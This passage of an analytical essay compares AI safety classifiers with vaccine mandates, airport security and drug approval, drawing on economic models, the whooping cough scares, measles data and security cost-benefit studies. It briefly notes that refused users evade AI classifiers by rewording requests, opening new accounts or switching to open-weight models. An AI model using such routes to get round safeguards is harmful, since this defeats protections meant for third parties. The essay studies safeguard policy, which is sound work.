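The strength of this pressure depends on how many customers would leave. The complaints about Fable 5 show that people were annoyed, but many may have stayed because it was still the best model for most of their work. A developer with a clear lead is less likely to lose annoyed customers than one whose rivals are equally good.

Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models how much companies would spend on safety purely to increase their profits. One AI developer supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot saves money but occasionally causes an accident. It might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency would then suffer a damaged reputation or a penalty.

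The developer first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each agency then negotiates a fee, decides how much more safety training to add, and competes for customers. Accidents cost an agency *b*/*n*^*β* for each unit of business, where *n* is the effective amount of safety training. A larger *b* means accidents cost the agency more, and a larger *β* means training reduces them faster.

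Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. The developer may spend too little, because its training makes every agency's chatbot safer but the developer recovers only part of that value through its fees.

These results depend on accidents hurting the agencies. If an agency does any safety training of its own, the total it aims for is proportional to *b*^(1/(1 + *β*)), which is the square root of *b* when *β* is 1. In that case, an agency that bore only a quarter of the cost of accidents would want half as much training and would have about twice as many accidents. If accidents cost the agencies nothing, neither they nor the developer would pay for any extra training.

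A romance scam comes close to that last case. The scammer pays for the chatbot, the victim is a stranger, and neither the victim nor the police may ever learn which chatbot wrote the messages. A travel agency may pay a developer more for a model that won't embarrass it, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help other users defraud strangers.

Tsoy's model may also be too optimistic about safeguards such as classifiers. It assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful, so it leaves out the friction that safeguards can cause. Its main version has only one developer, so users can't switch to a less restrictive competitor. It also excludes catastrophic risks, where the damage could far exceed what a company could pay.

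Regulation can make up for some of the missing incentive. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never lowers total investment in safety, and larger fines increase it by raising *b*. But too strict a standard may lead agencies to give up on AI or drive the developer out of the market. Laufer and colleagues (2025), whose work Tsoy discusses, modelled a single developer and a single business, and found that weak regulation could leave the AI less safe. This doesn't happen in Tsoy's model, which treats competition, bargaining and the cost of safety differently. Neither model is detailed enough to predict a particular law's effects, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement.

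Real customers also can't easily check what they are buying. A hospital can count how often a classifier interrupts its staff, but not how many attacks on other people's systems the classifier missed. If a developer quietly stopped blocking half of all harmful requests, most customers would notice only that the product interrupted them less often. They might notice the same thing if the developer spent millions on a more accurate classifier.

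### Why dependence could make restraint harder

Barnett argues that the most noticeable downsides of restraining AI will grow as people come to depend on it. The argument concerns governments that might want to halt the development of more powerful systems, but it also applies to everyday safeguards. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests will interrupt an employee who makes ten requests a day once every few months. If the employer hands the work to AI agents that make 5,000 requests a day, the same classifier will interrupt it about five times a day. By then, the employer may have no staff who remember how to do the work without AI.

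Barnett considers this kind of dependence hard to reverse, whereas the political influence of AI companies could be reversible. Investors who paid for data centres expecting better AI would also lose money from any slowdown. To reduce these losses, Barnett would let people keep using existing systems while governments restricted the training of new ones. That would do little for someone who objects to a classifier on an existing system.

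The benefits of safeguards may grow as well, since attackers can do more damage to an economy that runs on AI, though customers would find this harder to notice than the extra blocks. People can also depend on AI without liking it. Barnett acknowledges that misuse and job losses could turn people against AI, and someone who has lost a job to it may welcome restrictions on it.

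## Vaccine mandates and the loss of fear after disease declines

Doctors have been vaccinating people for more than two centuries, so the record of how support rises and falls is much longer for vaccines than for AI safeguards. Parents see the injection and the fever that sometimes follows, but not the illness the vaccine prevented.

### Chen's cycle

In the 1990s Robert Chen, a vaccine safety specialist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), argued that immunisation programmes tend to pass through the same stages. The World Health Organization now teaches his account, which *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Anaphylaxis* summarises roughly like this:

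1. Before there is a vaccine, the disease is common and nobody has side effects.
2. Coverage rises and disease falls. Side effects appear, some real and some only apparent.
3. Coverage is high and the disease is rare, so side effects attract most of the attention. Confidence drops, and then coverage does.
4. Outbreaks return, people regain confidence, and coverage recovers.
5. If the disease dies out completely, vaccination can stop, which ends the side effects too.

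Even an excellent vaccine's side effects can eventually outnumber cases of serious disease. Suppose a country has 500,000 births a year, a disease that kills 500 children a year, and a vaccine that seriously harms one child in 100,000. Once every child gets the vaccine, the disease might kill 2 children a year while the vaccine harms 5. The vaccine prevents about 100 deaths for every child it harms, but newspapers would have more vaccine injuries to report than deaths from the disease.

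Coincidence makes vaccines appear to have more side effects than they do. If a baby gets three vaccine doses in a year, 21 days of that year fall in the week after a dose. About 6% of the baby's illnesses that year would begin in those 21 days even if the vaccine caused none of them. A parent whose baby has a first seizure two days after a dose will naturally suspect the vaccine.

Ending a vaccination program is sometimes the right decision. In *Epidemiologic Methods in Immunization Programs*, Chen and Orenstein (1996) recall that an advisory committee recommended ending smallpox vaccination in the United States once the vaccine's complications posed a greater risk than smallpox did. Smallpox was disappearing worldwide by then, and it didn't come back. Whooping cough, by contrast, was still circulating when several countries turned against its vaccine in the 1970s.

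### Three countries that turned against a vaccine

In January 1974, doctors at a London children's hospital described 35 children, seen over 11 years, who had developed severe neurological problems soon after a whooping cough vaccination. Twelve of them had shown warning signs, such as convulsions, before the injection. Prabhu (2025), in *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare*, describes the alarm that followed in newspapers and on television. Whooping cough was by then an unfamiliar danger, as deaths had fallen from about 1,000 a year in the 1940s to 13 in 1974.

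Japan's scare began in the same period, when the country had few cases of whooping cough (pertussis) and no deaths. According to *Impact of Anti-Vaccine Movements on Pertussis Control* (Gangarosa, Galazka and colleagues, 1998), activists there argued that vaccination was no longer needed because "there was practically no more pertussis in the community". After two infants died within 24 hours of an injection, the health ministry suspended the vaccine in 1975 and later allowed it only for children over two.

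| Country | Coverage before | Coverage after | Whooping cough afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | about 80% | 30% by 1978 | over 102,500 reported cases and about 36 deaths, 1977–79 |
| Japan | nearly 80% in 1974 | 10% in 1976 | over 13,000 cases and 41 deaths in 1979 |
| Sweden | 90% in 1974 | 12% in 1979 | 3,370 cases a year per 100,000 children under five, 1980–83 |

Britain had two more epidemics before coverage recovered to 92% in 1992. Meanwhile, a large British study of children with brain disease estimated that the vaccine caused lasting damage about once in 310,000 injections. Later research found that even this estimate was too high. If 300,000 British children a year skipped three doses each, then by the original estimate they avoided about three cases of lasting damage a year. The first epidemic alone killed about 36 children, though a few of them would probably have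 died even with full coverage.

The recovery in Britain partly fits Chen's fourth stage. In December 1977, with 1,200 new cases a week, so many parents asked for the vaccine that it ran short. But the government also ran a publicity campaign and paid family doctors who met vaccination targets, and new research reassured people that the vaccine worked. We can't tell how much fear of the disease alone would have raised coverage.

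Japan instead switched to a new "acellular" vaccine from 1981. This vaccine contains selected parts of the bacterium and causes fewer fevers than the old "whole-cell" one. Whooping cough then fell sharply. Sweden's medical society also decided to wait for a better vaccine, but the wait was long, and the country continued to record more than 10,000 cases a year without returning to the old one.

### What a comparison of countries can prove

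Gangarosa and colleagues compared four countries that kept coverage high (Hungary, East Germany, Poland and the United States) with eight where opposition had disrupted vaccination. Whooping cough was 10 to 100 times less common in the first group.

These ratios are rough, as the researchers acknowledge, because countries differ in how doctors diagnose whooping cough and how many cases they report. In the table, about one reported patient in 320 died in Japan, compared with one in 2,850 in Britain. The disease was probably not nine times deadlier in Japan, so Japanese doctors may have reported mainly the serious cases.

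The researchers also chose the second group because earlier publications had documented that opposition had harmed those countries' whooping cough programmes, so it is less surprising that those countries did badly. That group may leave out countries where campaigns against the vaccine had little effect, and the United States, which had a vocal anti-vaccine movement and many lawsuits, is in the first group.

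Changes within each country are better evidence. In several countries, whooping cough increased after vaccination coverage fell and decreased after coverage recovered, while the climate and medical system stayed much the same. Together with controlled trials of the vaccine, this makes it very likely that lower coverage caused the epidemics.

But the comparison is much weaker evidence about why coverage fell. West Germany vaccinated only about 11% of children born in 1976 and 1983, and more than a third of these children had caught whooping cough by the time they started school, so the disease was still too common to forget. Gangarosa and colleagues blame doctors who considered it a normal part of childhood. In Italy, 87% of mothers in one survey thought whooping cough was dangerous, but in some regions only 20% of paediatricians recommended the vaccine. Swedish paediatricians lost confidence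 in the vaccine while cases were rising, partly because some vaccinated children had caught the disease.

Chen's account fits Japan closely, Britain fairly well, and Sweden only in part. It doesn't explain the low coverage in West Germany or Italy.

### Why vaccination can rise and fall in waves

The mathematical biologist Chris Bauch showed in *Imitation dynamics predict vaccinating behaviour* (2005) that waves of vaccination can arise simply because parents copy each other. As *The Effects of Imitation Dynamics on Vaccination Behaviours in SIR-Network Model* explains, parents in Bauch's model either vaccinate their newborns or don't, and they may switch to another family's choice if it seems to be working out better. The share who vaccinate changes according to

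d*x*/d*t* = *κx*(1 − *x*)(*ωI* − 1)

- *x* is the share of parents who vaccinate, and d*x*/d*t* is how fast it changes over time *t*.
- *I* is the share of the population that is infected now.
- *ω* measures how much parents worry about current infections compared with the vaccine. It is high when they think the disease is severe or easy to catch, and low when they think the vaccine is dangerous.
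- *κ* measures how quickly parents switch. It rises with how readily they copy each other and with how risky they think the vaccine is.

The model includes the term *x*(1 − *x*) because parents can only copy a different choice if they come across someone who made it. The term equals about 0.05 when 95% of parents vaccinate and 0.25 when half do. Other things being equal, a decline that starts at 95% is therefore about five times faster by the time coverage reaches 50%.

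Whether coverage rises or falls depends on the last bracket. If *ω* is 2,000, the two choices look equally good when 1 person in 2,000 is infected. When vaccination has nearly wiped out the disease, the bracket is close to −1 and coverage starts to fall. No outbreak follows at first because most children are still immune, so more parents copy those who skipped the injection. Eventually there are enough unvaccinated children for an epidemic. Infections then shoot past 1 in 2,000, and parents rush back to the vaccine. The disease becomes rare again, and the decline can start over.

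A scare makes this worse. If parents come to think the vaccine is twice as risky, *κ* doubles and *ω* halves, so they stop vaccinating twice as fast when there is no disease, and it takes twice as much disease to bring them back. Bauch's model reproduced the main features of the British whooping cough scare. This doesn't prove that parents were copying each other, because the model leaves out the publicity campaign and the payments to doctors, either of which could have produced part of the same curve.

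In this model, parents can refuse a vaccine even when they understand the disease correctly. When nearly everyone else vaccinates, an unvaccinated child is unlikely to catch measles in a given year. A parent who knew exactly how many deaths the vaccine prevents could still prefer to rely on other children being vaccinated if the vaccine seemed even slightly risky, so better evidence about prevented harm wouldn't change that choice.

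*The Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior in Social Contact Networks*, a later modeling paper, reports that copying other people's vaccination choices raises overall coverage when vaccination has few drawbacks, and may lower it when the drawbacks are large. Even when the drawbacks are few, copying produces clusters of people who refuse, and the disease can spread within those clusters. In *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs*, Fu, Zhuo and Chen (2025) also model people who are averse to vaccines, some of whom never change their minds.

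We can add a vaccine mandate to Bauch's equation as a penalty for refusing, *c*, measured relative to the vaccine's perceived risk. The bracket becomes (*ωI* + *c* − 1). If *c* is greater than 1, coverage rises even when there is no disease. So a mandate could in principle stop the cycle, as long as people keep supporting it. Information could also help. *The Interplay of Public Intervention and Private Choices in Determining the Outcome* finds that public efforts to promote vaccination can damp the waves and even allow a country to eliminate the disease.

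### Compulsion and its opponents

An 1853 Act required parents in England and Wales to have their babies vaccinated against smallpox or pay a fine, and from 1867 magistrates could fine the same parents repeatedly. The fines were hardest on the poor, and a labourer could lose his furniture over a sum that a lawyer would hardly notice. Parents also had reason to dislike the procedure itself. Vaccinators cut the skin and often used material from another child's arm, which occasionally passed on syphilis.

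Opponents of compulsory vaccination formed leagues, published newspapers and went to prison. In 1885, tens of thousands of people marched in Leicester, a city that came to rely mainly on isolating smallpox patients and their contacts. A royal commission then spent seven years studying vaccination. In 1898, Parliament added a conscience clause to the law, which excused parents who could satisfy magistrates that they sincerely believed vaccination would harm their child. Magistrates had granted more than 200,000 exemptions by the end of that year.

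The movement's members objected to the fines, the procedure and the state's power over their children. Forgetting smallpox can't explain much of this resistance, because an epidemic killed more than 40,000 people in England and Wales in the early 1870s and the movement grew stronger in the years that followed.

More recent mandates have often followed outbreaks. A measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in December 2014 infected more than 130 Californians, and the next year the state ended all exemptions except medical ones. The share of kindergartners with every required vaccine rose from 90.4% in 2014–15 to 95.6% in 2016–17. Nearly half of that rise came before the law took effect, partly because schools admitted fewer children on the condition that they catch up later. Medical exemptions then climbed from about 0.2% to 0.7% in two years, which suggests some parents had found doctors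 willing to help them avoid the requirement. California tightened the rules for medical exemptions in 2019.

Italy raised the number of compulsory childhood vaccines from 4 to 10 after a large measles outbreak in 2017, according to *Ten years of vaccinovigilance in Italy*. In New York, officials responded to a 2018–19 outbreak with an emergency mandate, fines and some school closures. Michaud (2026) reports in *Measles Elimination Status* that people in the affected areas received 60,000 doses within a few months. The outbreak was over by August 2019.

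### The United States in late 2026

In November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization decided that the United States had lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000. A country loses this status when the virus spreads there continuously for at least a year. American states reported 5,412 cases between January 2025 and November 13, 2026, with three deaths in 2025 and eight so far in 2026. Pennsylvania alone had confirmed nine deaths in 2026 by November 23, according to the American Hospital Association's *U.S. measles cases in 2026 now highest in 35 years* (2026).

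Controlling measles requires very high vaccination coverage. In a population with no immunity, one patient infects 12 to 18 others, so about 92% to 94% of people (1 − 1/12 to 1 − 1/18) have to be immune to stop the spread. Two doses of vaccine protect about 97% of those who get them, so coverage has to be roughly 95% to 97%. Among American kindergartners, coverage fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26. The share of kindergartners who weren't fully vaccinated grew by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.6%.

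CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026) reports that 4.2% of kindergartners had an exemption from at least one vaccine in 2025–26, up from 3.6% the year before. The rate has set a record four years in a row. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026) points out that medical exemptions haven't increased since 2019–20, so religious and personal objections account for the whole rise.

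Florida may go further and stop requiring four vaccines for school entry. They protect against hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis (Sheridan, 2026, *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*). The proposal doesn't cover measles. A group of family doctors and other opponents have challenged it, arguing that the health department didn't follow proper procedures, and the hearing is set for December 14-18 (WUSF, 2026, *Hearing for physicians' challenge to end vaccine requirements set for Dec. 14-18*). Sexton (2026), in *‘Ambitious’ timeline means DeSantis could pass new vax rules before he leaves*, thinks the judge's decision to speed up the case could let Governor Ron DeSantis finish the change before he leaves office on January 5.

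The federal government has also moved towards fewer vaccines. In August 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a childhood schedule of 11 immunisations. According to KTVU's *Vaccination rates for US students entering kindergarten fall as exemptions climb*, the order also recommended replacing the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with three separate injections given at different visits.

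On Chen's account, this much measles should be bringing people back to the vaccine, and in some places it has. New Mexico had an outbreak of 99 cases in 2025, and CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year’s outbreak* (2026) reports a 55% increase in uptake there, although some parents may only have brought forward doses they had already planned. Neighbouring Texas had a much bigger outbreak, yet it passed a law making exemptions easier to get, as Dayton Daily News' *National childhood vaccination rates fall again as exemptions set another record* notes.

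National coverage figures change slowly after outbreaks, because most children who started kindergarten in autumn 2025 were due their first dose around 2021. Exemptions should change faster, since many parents file them when a child starts school. Yet exemptions rose to a record in autumn 2025, even though the outbreaks had been in the news for months.

### How much the missing disease explains

Measles became rare in the United States long before measles vaccination coverage fell. Coverage was 94.7% in 2011 and 95.2% in 2019–20, after two decades in which most young parents had never seen a case. If the absence of disease were enough to erode support, coverage should have fallen by then. School mandates probably helped sustain it, but coverage fell after 2020 even though most states kept their mandates.

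Trust is more likely to be what changed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Vaccine skepticism has risen in the U.S. and in many other countries* reports that trust in vaccine safety has fallen in most surveyed countries since 2015, and that the decline deepened during the COVID-19 pandemic as arguments over mandates spread to routine vaccines. South Korea, where memories of MERS had helped the country respond quickly to COVID-19, had one of the steepest drops. American politics has probably reduced trust further. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was a leading opponent of vaccines before he took office, and experts quoted in CBS News' *School vaccination rates inch down again to record low as exemptions* blame turmoil caused by federal health officials.

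Distrust mattered in the 1970s as well. British parents had recently learned that thalidomide, a drug prescribed for morning sickness, had killed or disabled thousands of babies. Doctors also disagreed about the whooping cough vaccine. In a 1977 newspaper survey, 47 of 97 family doctors said they wouldn't recommend it unless a parent asked. A parent who followed her doctor's advice might have skipped the vaccine without underestimating the disease.

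Some side effects are also real. The old whooping cough vaccine often caused fever and pain, and occasionally convulsions from high fever, though these did no lasting harm. In 1955, some American children received polio vaccine that contained live virus. About 200 of them became paralysed and 10 died, according to *Vaccine confidence in China after the Changsheng vaccine incident*. This was far worse than any harm researchers established from the whooping cough vaccine, but Americans soon went back to vaccinating against polio, perhaps because they still feared the disease. The government had also tightened its safety rules, so this comparison supports Chen's idea but doesn't prove it.

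Other children miss vaccines because they are hard to get. About 280,000 American kindergartners had no record of full measles vaccination in 2025–26. Only about 155,000 kindergartners had an exemption from any vaccine, so at least 125,000 of those without a complete record had no exemption. Some had probably had the vaccine and lost the paperwork, while others may have had no regular doctor. Canada lost its measles elimination status in 2025, and an expert quoted in CIDRAP's *Canada loses measles elimination status after record year of outbreaks* (2025) pointed to a shortage of family doctors and cuts to public health outreach. Reminding families how dangerous measles is would do little good if they can't get an appointment.

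The absence of disease seems to make a vaccination programme fragile, and a scare or a loss of trust then causes most of the fall in coverage. That would explain why Japan's coverage collapsed within two years of a scare, and why American coverage stayed high for two decades without a scare strong enough to lower it. The contribution of each cause is harder to estimate, because in most of these countries several occurred together.

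### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

A classifier's false positives resemble a vaccine's side effects because both continue no matter how rare the danger becomes, and can end up as the only part of the programme that anyone notices. People can also blame either safeguard for problems it didn't cause. Parents blamed the whooping cough vaccine for seizures that would have happened anyway, and users of Fable 5 could easily blame its hidden limits for ordinary mistakes.

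Developers might also learn from countries' switch to a gentler whooping cough vaccine. The acellular version causes fewer fevers but is somewhat less effective, and whooping cough has since increased in countries that use it. Anthropic's August update to its biology classifier may have involved a similar trade-off. Doctors can count whooping cough cases, but outsiders have no similar count of the misuse that a gentler classifier lets through.

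The comparison is weaker when it comes to who benefits. A vaccinated child gets much of the protection herself, so a parent who fears measles has a selfish reason to accept the injection, but a biologist blocked by an AI safeguard gets only a tiny share of its benefit. AI safeguards might therefore lose support more easily than vaccines. However, parents may feel much more strongly about letting someone inject a healthy baby than a programmer feels about a refused request.

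Researchers can also run a randomised trial of a vaccine before its general release. If 100 people in the unvaccinated half catch the disease and 10 in the vaccinated half do, the vaccine prevented 90% of cases. Chen and Orenstein point out that withholding a vaccine for another experiment would be unethical once it has passed such a trial, but by then the evidence exists. Researchers can also use that evidence to estimate how many lives vaccines have saved. A parent who doubts a vaccine can at least look at the trial results, but nobody has comparable evidence that an AI classifier prevents biological attacks.

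The measles vaccine has worked well for decades. Viruses can evolve, but they can't deliberately look for ways around a school's vaccination rules, as people do with AI safeguards. Someone whose request is refused can reword it, open another account or switch to an open-weight model, so a classifier that stopped nearly everything in last year's tests may stop much less now. An AI developer therefore has to keep proving that its safeguard works, and each new bypass gives critics another reason to think it doesn't.

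Chen's fourth stage also depends on people noticing the outbreaks. British parents in 1977 could read reports of 1,200 new whooping cough cases a week and get their children vaccinated. If a developer weakened its safeguards and scams increased, most victims wouldn't know AI was involved, so they would have no reason to ask for the safeguards back. A biological attack would be much easier to notice, but it could kill a great many people before anyone could restore the safeguards.

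## Airport security and the survival of measures whose benefits are hidden

Whooping cough vaccination lost support in several countries even though it worked. By contrast, passengers at American airports had to take off their shoes at the checkpoint for almost two decades, though nobody could point to an attack that the rule had stopped. If a visible inconvenience and a hidden benefit were enough to end support for a safeguard, the shoe rule should have ended much sooner.

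### Security theatre and its uses

The security technologist Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theatre" for measures that reassure people more than they protect them. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) gives the example of the National Guard soldiers who stood in US airports after September 11, 2001, with no bullets in their guns. He thinks politicians tend to respond to a frightening attack by guarding against its specific details. Screeners check shoes because one man hid a bomb in his, but the next bomber can hide one somewhere else. The defences Schneier considers most effective, such as intelligence and ordinary police work, are mostly invisible and don't help politicians get re-elected.

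The public can't see the attacks that shoe checks and detectives prevent. But every passenger sees the shoe checks, so a politician can at least get credit for the effort. A safeguard may therefore survive without visible results if people can see the work being done.

Schneier thinks theatre is sometimes worthwhile. *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) describes a hospital that put electronic tags on newborn babies to prevent abductions, which happened to about one American baby in 375,000. He thought the tags were mainly a cheap way to reassure mothers, whose fear exceeded the risk. He also thought the soldiers with empty guns had probably been a good idea, because people were too scared to fly. On this view, reassurance is useful when it brings fear closer to the real danger, and harmful when it makes people feel safer than they are. Schneier still considered most theatre a bad trade-off,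 and by 2009 he wanted leaders to reassure people by staying calm instead.

### What the airport tests measured

In June 2015, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that government testers had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, John Roth, called the results of another round of tests at eight airports "disappointing and troubling", according to The Washington Times (2015). He blamed the technology, the procedures and the staff.

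There had been earlier warnings. In his Senate testimony, *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016) counted eight covert testing audits since 2004. According to *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), a later audit found that nine weaknesses exposed by undercover tests were still officially unresolved in September 2018.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) lost its acting head after the 2015 disclosure but kept its job of screening passengers. People can cite a failed test as a reason to abolish a measure or to do more of it. Officials chose to do more, and the homeland security secretary ordered a series of fixes.

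The failure rate is also hard to apply to real attackers. John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, called the testers "super terrorists" because they knew the screening procedures in detail. An ordinary terrorist might be caught more often, although taping an item to one's back requires little inside knowledge.

The tests also can't measure deterrence, because every test begins with someone who has already decided to carry a bomb to the airport. Someone who gave up the idea for fear of arrest never appears in the results. He might have given up even if the checkpoint would have missed his bomb, since he had no way to know that. (Headlines about 67 failures may have encouraged a few people like him, which gives officials a genuine reason for secrecy as well as a convenient one.)

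Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation whom Rahmanan interviewed, thinks deterrence is real and points to the early 1970s. Hijackings of US airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, after the government began screening all passengers in January 1973. Chance would not easily explain so large a drop, but screening probably wasn't the only cause. The United States and Cuba, a favourite destination of hijackers, agreed the same winter to return or prosecute them. Still, hijackings were once common enough for a change in their number to be meaningful, while bombings of American airliners have been far too rare for that.

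The rule that made airline passengers take off their shoes at security shows how little anyone can learn from the absence of attacks. It began in 2006, about five years after Richard Reid tried to set off a bomb in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami (Michigan Public, *Shoes off at the airport?*, 2025). Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended it at every US airport on July 8, 2025 (Ali, *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening*, 2025). She said better technology and other layers of screening had made it unnecessary.

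According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, undercover investigators soon questioned whether the scanners could reliably detect threats hidden in footwear. In a letter that Capitol Releases reproduces, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that the department bring the rule back, citing reports that some of the body scanners "can't scan shoes". The department had classified a key finding and restricted it to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership, which would have had to fix the problem.

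Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing in November that the shoes-on policy had never put travellers at risk (Stepheny Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*). He may be right, but the public can't check. Meanwhile, the TSA was considering relaxing more of its rules (Hirasuna, 2026, *TSA considers easing some airport security rules 25 years after 9/11*).

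### How many attacks would justify the cost?

Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, have a way to judge a security measure without first agreeing on how likely an attack is. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, calculate how often attacks would have to happen for the measure to be worth its cost:

break-even attacks per year = annual cost / (loss from one attack × reduction in risk)

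An attack here means one that would succeed if there were no security. The reduction in risk is the share of such attacks that the measure stops and that everything else already in place would not stop.

They applied this to air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights in case of a hijacking. Marshals cost the government and airlines about $1.2 billion a year, and Stewart and Mueller put the loss from an attack like those of September 11 at $50 billion. They estimated that the other defences would already foil about 93% of such attacks. If marshals were on board 10% of the time and always succeeded, they would stop a tenth of the remaining 7%, or a little under one attack in a hundred. Rounding that up to 1% gives 1.2 / (50 × 0.01), so the marshals are worthwhile only if there would otherwise be at least 2.4 such attacks every year. (Without the rounding, it is about four.)

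A second cockpit barrier does much better. Crew members pull this light gate across the aisle whenever the cockpit door has to open during a flight. Fitting every US airliner with one would cost about $13.5 million a year and reduce the risk by about 5 percentage points. The barriers would be worthwhile if there were one attack every 200 years.

Most of the inputs are educated guesses. The 93%, for example, assumes that each of 11 separate measures before boarding has a 10% chance of catching a hijacker. But the gap between 2.4 attacks a year and one in 200 years is so wide that even quite large errors wouldn't close it. When Stewart and Mueller doubled both the marshals' effect and the loss from an attack, the marshals still needed more than one attack every two years to justify their cost. An earlier study of theirs, which Schneier quotes in *Cost/Benefit Analysis of Airline Security*,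 put the cost per life saved at $180 million for air marshals and $800,000 for hardened cockpit doors. The government was still spending about a billion dollars a year on marshals in 2016, which shows that a poor measure can last.

The benefit of screening is harder to judge. *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) estimates that all the defences together, counting the chance that the bomb fails or the plane survives it, would defeat 93.1% of a terrorist organisation's attempts to attack a plane with a passenger-borne bomb. The estimate falls to 90.1% without checkpoint screening, and is essentially the same whether or not passengers take off their shoes.

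Removing checkpoints raises a bomber's chance of success by three percentage points, from 6.9% to 9.9%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Deterrence could matter even more. Stewart and Mueller assume 0.15 undeterred attempts a year, which on their figures means a successful bombing about once in 97 years with checkpoints and once in 67 years without. If removing checkpoints also tripled the number of attempts, it would be about once in 22 years. Nobody knows whether attempts would triple or hardly change, so the model can't show whether checkpoints are worth having. It gives better grounds for doubting particular rules, such as the one about shoes, that could be dropped without removing the rest of the checkpoint.

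### Passengers who drove instead

The inconvenience of airport security also had a harmful effect that passengers didn't see, which was that some people stopped flying. At the end of 2002, US airports began screening all checked bags for explosives. The main machines raised false alarms on almost 30% of bags, and at most airports travellers had to carry their luggage to an extra queue. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) measured how many people stopped flying as a result in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*.

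Airports started screening bags on different dates, so the researchers could compare those that had begun with those that hadn't. They also compared passengers starting their journey at an airport with those only changing planes there, whose bags weren't screened again. Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6%, and by about 9% at the 50 busiest airports. It had no detectable effect on connecting passengers, which makes it unlikely that something else at those airports was putting people off. The drop was about 16% for trips under 500 miles from the busiest airports, which are the easiest to replace by driving.

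Driving is much more dangerous than flying. Blalock and colleagues estimated that baggage screening led people to give up 3.2 million trips in the last quarter of 2002, or about 8.6 million individual flights. In separate research on the months after September 11, they had found about 15 extra road deaths for every million fewer passengers boarding planes. Multiplying that rate by 8.6 million flights gives about 129 road deaths, so screening would have had to prevent the loss of a fairly full airliner that quarter just to offset them.

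The 129 is a rough figure, as the researchers acknowledge. Their list of dates also suggests that it is too high for that quarter, since 33 of the 50 busiest airports began screening bags only after November 19. It is closer to an estimate for one full quarter with screening everywhere. The researchers couldn't measure how long the effect lasted, and they expected passengers to return as the queues improved. Yet a passage quoted in Schneier (2013), *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, attributes to them an estimate of 500 extra deaths a year and adds up the losses over a decade, apparently by multiplying the figure for one quarter by four and then by ten.

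Even so, this is better evidence than the laboratory experiment in which a heavy penalty on a moderate risk pushed people towards a worse one, because here real travellers avoided an inconvenient safeguard by choosing a more dangerous alternative.

Airports also made screening less inconvenient. By the end of 2003, seven had installed machines that screened bags out of sight, so passengers there just handed over their luggage. Later, the TSA's PreCheck programme gave vetted travellers a faster lane, much as trusted access to AI gives verified users fewer blocks. Stewart and Mueller estimate that PreCheck saved $110 million in screening costs in 2016 and slightly improved security, because screeners could concentrate on everyone else.

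### Drug approval and the patients nobody counts

Drug regulators have the opposite problem from AI developers, because the harm their caution causes is hidden. If a regulator approves a drug that kills people, the victims are identifiable and their families can hire lawyers. But if it delays a drug that would have saved people, those people die of the disease they already had, and few of their relatives ever learn that a treatment was waiting for approval.

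Suppose a new heart drug would save 2,000 lives a year. There is a 5% chance that it has a hidden side effect that would kill 1,000 people before anyone noticed, and another year of trials would reveal it. Waiting would prevent 50 deaths on average, but 2,000 people would die without the drug. The official who decides risks being known for 1,000 deaths if they approve it, and will probably never hear about the 2,000 deaths if they wait.

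In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) delayed approval of thalidomide because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. Her caution spared many American families, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. Congress then tightened the law in 1962, requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had more than halved the flow of new drugs and done more harm than good, though other researchers disputed how much of the decline it had caused.

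The AIDS epidemic made the harm caused by slow drug approval visible. People with AIDS knew they were dying, knew which drugs were in trials, and could find each other and organise. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters. The agency had been under pressure to be careful for decades, but it soon announced faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening diseases.

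Some of the friction from AI safeguards is hidden in the same way. When a safeguard stops a job that a programmer left running overnight, the programmer knows what went wrong. But a patient who asks about blue lips, gets a vaguer answer from a weaker model and goes to hospital a day late may never connect the delay to the answer. Developers will therefore hear too little about some of the harm their safeguards cause, as well as the harm they prevent.

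### What protects a measure and what wears it down

These cases suggest four conditions that affect whether a safeguard with hidden benefits loses support or becomes hard to remove.

A safeguard is more likely to last when people can easily picture the disaster it is meant to prevent. Millions of airline passengers knew about the shoe bomber. Japanese parents in 1974 could not picture whooping cough as easily, because it had become rare.

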